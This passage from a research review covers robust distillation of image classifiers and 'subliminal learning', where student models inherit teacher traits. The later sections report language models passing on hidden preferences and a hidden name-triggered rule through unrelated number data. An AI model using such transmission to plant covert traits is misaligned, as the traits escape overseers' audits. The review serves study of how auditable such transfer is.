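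Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, avoided computing gradients. They compared how the two networks' outputs change between opposite perturbations:

$$D\big(s(x+\delta)-s(x-\delta),\; t(x+\delta)-t(x-\delta)\big) ,$$

where $D$ is here a measure of difference such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\delta$ is an attack computed during training. To first order, each change equals $2\delta$ times the network's Jacobian, so matching the changes also matches the Jacobians along $\delta$. The approximation is good for robust networks. Under random noise of up to 8/255, the part that it misses was only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output's size for three robust teachers. This makes the linearity assumption in Shao's proof more plausible for such teachers, though random noise is a milder test than an attack.

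Lee and colleagues added the term to methods that already train on attacked pictures. For a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.77% to 28.79% for one method and from 28.06% to 30.32% for another. They also ran a kind of control that Shao's study lacks, replacing the teacher's change in output with zero, which rewards a constant output. This gave about 26%, so the teacher's response to the perturbations added nearly 3 points beyond what smoothing alone provides.

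Matching the gradients directly hardly helped here, with 25.33% at best. But when Shao and colleagues added gradient alignment to training on attacked pictures, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 20.73% to between 25.85% and 27.50%, depending on the version. The two studies differ in data set, attack and label weight, and it isn't clear which of these matters. Lee and colleagues blame optimisation, because a small weight on the gradient term left the gradients unmatched and a large one kept the training loss from falling. Srinivas and Fleuret had similar trouble with deep students.

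### Attacking the student during distillation

Goldblum and colleagues' own remedy was to attack the student while it learns. Their method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), minimises

$$\lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,q(x)\big) ,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation within the budget that most increases the student's own loss. Both sets of probabilities in the first term use the temperature $T$. The student sees the attacked picture but has to reproduce the teacher's output on the clean one, so ARD amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of labels. As with noise given only to the student, this reduces the student's sensitivity whatever the teacher's derivatives are.

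The method can therefore produce a robust student from a teacher with no robustness. The students were MobileNetV2 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without the label term in the loss, and tested with a 20-step attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on labels | no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
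| ARD, standard ResNet18 teacher | 0.0% | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| ARD, robust ResNet18 teacher | 44.46% | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD, robust WideResNet teacher | 56.61% | 82.63% | 50.42% |

Most of the student's robustness comes from the attacks during training. A student with a robust ResNet18 teacher has robust accuracy 5.6 points higher than one with a standard teacher and 3.3 points higher than one trained on labels. That student is also more robust than its teacher, so it isn't just copying the teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the teacher the attacked picture, the student's clean and robust accuracy both fell.

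ARD works with teachers that passed on little robustness through their clean outputs alone. It raised the student of the robust WideResNet from 21.69% to 50.42%. On CIFAR-100, a student trained with ARD reached 27.64%, compared with 22.80% for adversarial training and 28.36% for the teacher. However, ARD took 41 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5 for distillation on clean pictures, and Shao and colleagues could not get it to converge on ImageNet.

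The label term also reduces robustness here. In Goldblum's experiments, robust accuracy fell from 50.42% to 13.09% when the label and distillation terms had equal weights. Shao and colleagues found their gradient alignment comparable to ARD on CIFAR-10 (17.81% and 20.73%), but they used equal weights in that comparison. They acknowledge that ARD is more robust without labels, though its clean accuracy is then much lower.

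### Why stronger teachers can give weaker students

In the ARD table, the WideResNet is 12 points more robust than the ResNet18, but its student gains almost nothing. Later work found that a stronger teacher can even harm the student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used a successor to ARD to distill a range of robust networks into ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. The table covers four teachers, all WideResNets, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial training without a teacher gave 46.46%.

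| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Drop from best to last pass | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |

The student of the most robust teacher does worse than it would have without that teacher. These results don't fit an earlier explanation that a small student can't keep up with a very large teacher. The smallest of the four teachers, the 28-10 network, has the worst student, while the much larger 70-16 network has a good one.

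The students of the two bad teachers suffer from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks and then falls while accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising. Lee and Chung link this to the last column, which shows how often an attack on the student also affects the teacher. If $\delta_S$ is the attack on the student and $\delta_T$ the attack on the teacher, they call an example transferable when

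$$\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,t(x)\big) \ge \mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,t(x+\delta_T)\big) .$$

In other words, when a picture is attacked to fool the student, the teacher's output is at least as close to its output on the picture attacked to fool the teacher as to its output on the clean picture. A good teacher can still give the right answer, but with less confidence. The two bad teachers stayed almost certain on most attacked pictures, so their outputs were nearly plain labels.

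The most direct evidence that certainty in the training targets harms the student's robustness comes from an experiment by Lee and Chung, who mixed increasing amounts of the true label into a good teacher's outputs. As they added more, the student's predictions on attacked pictures varied more with the choice of training data, and this variation was associated with overfitting.

The evidence about transferable examples is weaker. With the 73.71% teacher, training on all 50,000 pictures gave 44.42% robust accuracy, training without the transferable ones gave 43.05%, and training on the 4,839 transferable ones alone gave 44.00%. The differences are small, although fewer than a tenth of the pictures did almost as well as the full set. Whether a picture counts as transferable also depends on the teacher's confidence, since a confident teacher's output tends to stay near its clean value. Low transferability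 may therefore be another sign of overconfidence rather than a separate cause.

Their remedy uses confidence directly. It multiplies each example's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked picture,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k ,$$

which is zero for a certain answer and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for ten equally likely classes. Examples on which the teacher is certain then count for almost nothing. Added to Lee and colleagues' indirect gradient matching, the weighting raised the student of the 73.71% teacher from 44.94% to 50.34%. With a teacher that already worked well, it made almost no difference (52.55% and 52.69%).

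### Pictures the student cannot learn robustly

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (ICML 2026), the same two researchers describe low transferability as a symptom and look for its cause in particular training pictures. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each of two kinds of adversarial training and for distillation from each of four teachers. They took each network at its most robust point and collected the training pictures that all 60 got wrong, which they call the robustly unlearnable set. It contained 8,979 of the 50,000 pictures for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10.

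Larger networks can evidently learn to classify many pictures robustly that smaller ones can't. A strong teacher may therefore be rightly confident about a picture because of features that a smaller student can't represent.

The theory models this as a two-class problem with labels $y = \pm1$. Each input has several patches, one containing the signal and the rest random noise. The signal lies along a direction $u$ in learnable examples and a different direction $v$ in unlearnable ones. The student has one hidden layer whose weights must be perpendicular to $v$, so the signal in unlearnable examples doesn't affect its output. Both teachers are robust and confident on the learnable examples. On the unlearnable ones, the good teacher outputs 0, which means a probability of one half for each class, while the bad teacher uses $v$ to classify them correctly with high confidence.

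The gradient of the distillation loss shows why confidence hurts. If $f_t$ is the teacher's output on the clean input, $f_s$ the student's on the attacked one and $\sigma$ the logistic function, the derivative of the loss with respect to $y f_s$ is

$$\sigma(y f_s) - \sigma(y f_t) .$$

On an unlearnable example, the student starts with an output near 0, so the first term is about 0.5. With the good teacher, the second term is also 0.5, and the example has no effect on training. With a bad teacher whose output has size 5, the derivative is −0.49, close to the −0.5 that a plain label would give. The student can then lower the loss only by memorising the noise in the other patches. The paper proves that this memorised noise eventually outweighs the robust signal the student has learned, and that the good teacher's uncertainty prevents this.

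In this account, a teacher is good because it also fails to learn the examples that the student cannot learn, not because it is the better network. However, the model assumes that the student cannot learn these examples at all, whereas a real student might learn an image partially or late in training. The theorem also covers only a few unlearnable examples, a number that can grow no faster than the logarithm of the input dimension, while a ResNet-18 has thousands.

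An experiment with self-distillation supports the view that a teacher's confidence matters more than its size. A network overfitted less when it learned from an earlier copy of itself saved at its most robust point, and more when it learned from a copy saved at the end of training. The two teachers had the same architecture, so a difference in capacity can't explain the result.

The theory suggests choosing a teacher by measuring its average entropy on the pictures that the student's architecture can't learn robustly. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports that this entropy is a strong indicator of the student's robustness, while the teacher's own robust accuracy clearly is not. Finding those pictures requires training many networks of the student's kind, but the same pictures can be used to test every candidate teacher.

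The same idea may explain the failures of distillation on clean pictures. In ARD, too, the teacher contributes only its outputs on clean pictures. Those outputs seem to help most by showing how sure a robust network can be about each picture, and this information is lost when the teacher is almost certain or when a label term overrides it. They contain much less information about how the teacher responds to particular perturbations, which is why matching that response still adds robustness. One could test the role of the unlearnable pictures by softening a strong teacher's outputs on those pictures alone and comparing the result with softening its outputs on an equal number of other pictures.

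## Whether inheritance depends on shared starting weights

A student trained on a teacher's outputs can acquire a trait of the teacher that has nothing to do with the training data. Cloud and others described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, gave a language model a preference for cats and had it write number sequences. Another copy of the same model, trained on those numbers, chose the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a copy trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

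The original explanation for inheritance is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. If that is right, the student might inherit the teacher's sensitivity to small perturbations in the same way.

### The theorem for one small step

Cloud and others proved that, with shared starting weights, one small imitation step can't move the student against the direction in which the teacher changed, whatever inputs it trains on. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a compact version of the argument. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta$ the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let $G(x)$ be the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, at input $x$. (The Jacobian used for attacks contains derivatives with respect to the input instead.)

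1. To first order, the teacher's outputs at $x$ differ from the student's by $G(x)\Delta$.
2. The student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, which changes its weights by $s = \eta\,G(x)^\top G(x)\Delta$.
3. The inner product of the two changes is
$$\Delta^\top s = \eta\,\|G(x)\Delta\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, $\Delta$. The step is perpendicular to $\Delta$ only if $\Delta$ left the teacher's outputs at $x$ unchanged. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step on some task, then to first order the student's step can't raise the loss on that task, even if $x$ is unrelated to it.

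A linear network with two weights shows that the guarantee is weak. Suppose the teacher's first weight rose by 0.1 and its second stayed the same. The student trains on the input $(1,3)$ with learning rate $\eta = 0.05$, so its weights change by $0.05 \times 0.1 \times (1,3) = (0.005,\ 0.015)$. The first weight moves in the right direction, but the second moves three times as far, even though the teacher's second weight did not change. A further step on the input $(1,-3)$ brings the total change to $(0.012,\ -0.006)$. With varied inputs, the changes to the second weight tend to cancel, while the changes to the first add up.

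If the teacher and student start from different random weights, step 1 fails. Their outputs then differ mainly because their starting weights differ, and the student's updates to correct for this have no particular relation to what the teacher learned.

### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud and others demonstrated the effect with a small digit classifier, and Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits with the first ten outputs, one per digit. The other three have no meaning and receive no training, but their values shift as training changes the hidden layers they share with the first ten.

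The student starts from the teacher's starting weights and learns only to match the three meaningless outputs on 60,000 images of random noise, never training on a digit or a class output. It still classified an average of 55.28% of the MNIST test digits correctly, with single runs ranging from 26.31% to 76.04%. This agrees with the original result, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives as over 50%.

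Li, Ying and colleagues ran the control with different starting weights, using a network with one hidden layer.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Teacher's starting weights | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Teacher's starting weights, no distillation | 8.37% |
| Teacher's starting weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |
| Teacher's starting weights, only the extra outputs' weights trained | 8.37% |

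With different starting weights, the student does no better than guessing. The last two rows show that the skill passes through the hidden layer. Noise also worked better than real digit images. Li, Ying and colleagues attribute this to noise varying in every direction, which fits the earlier result that showing both networks noise transfers derivatives that ordinary pictures leave undetermined.

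### From one step to many

The theorem covers one training step from the shared weights, but real students take hundreds. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients at every step, one for matching the extra outputs and one for classifying digits. The inner product of the two gradients was positive on 78.1% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075. Random directions in a network with about 270,000 weights would have a typical cosine of 0.002, so the alignment is very weak.

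To test whether this alignment matters, they removed the part of each update that would have improved digit classification. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The test is somewhat one-sided because it kept the updates that made classification worse, but it still shows that a student can match these outputs without learning the digits. Many weight changes would fit the extra outputs, and from a shared start, training happens to find ones that also help with digits.

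Madl's results support this. Across 54 kinds of noise, the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total change predicted the student's final accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Final accuracy had little correlation with how closely the student ended up matching the extra outputs (−0.13). But the first-order formula becomes less accurate as the teacher moves further. As the teacher trained longer, the cosine between the predicted and actual first update fell from 0.98 to 0.87.

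Li, Ying and colleagues extend the derivation to many teacher steps. They split the student's update into three parts. The first always helps, while the other two come from changing derivatives and from the teacher's other training examples. The helpful part dominates in the long run if the other two average out to zero, which the researchers assume but don't prove.

### Which weights have to match

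The control with different starting weights is weaker evidence than it seems that inheritance depends on shared starting weights. Training never changes the weights of the student's class outputs. If those weights differ from the teacher's, even a perfect copy of the teacher's hidden layer would pass through unrelated random weights and give random answers.

In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) replaced the student's starting weights one layer at a time. New weights for the class outputs reduced the student's accuracy to chance, and new weights for the extra outputs severely lowered it. New weights in both hidden layers also lowered accuracy, but it recovered when the networks had enough extra outputs. Students with one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher also learned to classify digits, as did a convolutional student.

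The theorem can't explain these students' success, because their hidden layers start with nothing in common with the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues attribute the success to a kind of reconstruction. Each extra output is a fixed random combination of the hidden layer's values, so matching enough of them on enough noise images forces the student to build a similar hidden layer. With only 1,000 images per pass, accuracy levelled off at about 29% however many extra outputs there were, but with many more images, a single extra output was enough to reach about 83%.

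Shared starting weights don't guarantee success either. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, even students that shared all their starting weights with the teacher failed, mainly because noisy gradients pushed the weights of the extra outputs away from the teacher's.

### Language models with different starting weights

Early results for language models also suggested that the networks must match. For example, Cloud and others found that an owl preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this much more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, mostly with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on the numbers. They trained control students on numbers from models without the preference.

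The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the median increase among those students alone, so it overstates the typical effect wherever few students qualified.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
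| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more such students than chance would produce, so transfer doesn't require the same starting weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture.

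In the table, "starting weights" means the random weights before a model's first training on text, but in the theorem it means the weights that the teacher and student both start from, which in these experiments are the finished model's. Only the "same model" rows meet the theorem's condition, and they show by far the strongest transfer. The theorem may well explain why transfer is stronger in those rows, but it can't explain the transfer in the others. Sharing only the random weights increased transfer in Pythia but not clearly in OLMo.

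Students made from the same model as their teacher no longer had an advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from its text. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from another model passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own model.

### What carries the preference

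Part of the signal is visible in the data, in how often each teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced each teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only these frequencies. The resulting sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model for Pythia and 5% to 36% for OLMo.

Transfer also depends on how well the teacher transmits a preference and how well the student picks it up, which develop separately during training. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from 13 stages of a model's training. The product of one number for the teacher and one for the student, corrected for how close their stages were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. Weak transfer between two copies of one model therefore doesn't show that the teacher would be harmless to another student.

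Madl traced one kind of transfer to the output layer. He trained Pythia-410M to favour one word and left that word out of the student's loss, but the student's probability for the word still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. A language model's output layer has a weight vector for each word, and the vectors of related words overlap, so training that makes "eight" and "nine" more likely also makes "seven" more likely. When Madl removed the overlap between the favoured word and its neighbours, the student's probability for the favoured word fell below 0.001.

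Separately trained models develop similar overlaps, so transfer through these overlaps doesn't need shared weights. The preference passed to an independently trained model with 3 billion parameters at least as well as to a copy of the teacher's original model (0.58 versus 0.53). Other traits seem to rely on connections specific to one network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made transfer considerably stronger, probably because it gave them more arbitrary connections in common.

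Even between copies of the same model, students usually fall well short of their teachers on harder traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to count letters with 95.2% accuracy. Training a student on that model's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, closing 48% of the gap. Another teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network and explained 92% of their variance, but its student explained only 38%. A third student learned a hidden rule to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name, but followed it only 23.5% of the time.

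### Consequences for adversarial examples

All these studies measured preferences, skills or other behaviour, not input gradients or fooling rates. There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether shared starting weights make a student easier to fool with its teacher's adversarial examples.

The theorem gives some reason to expect inheritance. If a student's weights move all the way to its teacher's, its outputs on perturbed pictures and its input gradients must match too, but a partial move guarantees much less. In the example with two weights, the change to the teacher's weights raised its output on the input $(1,-1)$ by 0.1, but the student's first step lowered its own output by 0.01. The theorem constrains the direction of the student's step in weight space, but the student's output on a particular perturbed picture can still move in the opposite direction to the teacher's.

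Shared starting weights could also produce shared weaknesses without the student imitating the teacher. A linear student keeps its starting weights in every direction in which the training data don't vary. The earlier linear example showed one case of this, and *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves it in general. A linear teacher trained on the same data does the same. If both started with the same weights, a perturbation in one of those directions affects them equally. The student didn't learn this weakness from its teacher, because a network with the same starting weights that trained on labels alone would also have it.

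The usual independent student, with its own random starting weights, can't separate the effect of shared starting weights from the effect of imitating the teacher. Separating them takes four students with the teacher's architecture. Two would start from the teacher's starting weights and two from new ones, and in each pair, one would learn from the teacher and the other from labels. If the teacher's adversarial examples fool the two label-trained students at different rates, the difference comes from the starting weights. If they fool a distilled student more often than the label-trained student in its pair, the increase comes from imitation. Comparing that increase between the pairs would show whether shared starting weights strengthen the effect of imitation. Mason-Williams and colleagues used controls with the teacher's starting weights, but mainly compared them on unperturbed inputs.

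A network can inherit some weaknesses from another without sharing its starting weights. Ojha and colleagues found modest inheritance between networks such as ResNet50 and ResNet18, whose layers differ too much for them to start from the same weights. Their vision transformer passed on almost no weaknesses to a ResNet18, so some similarity between the networks may still matter, as it does when language models pass on preferences.
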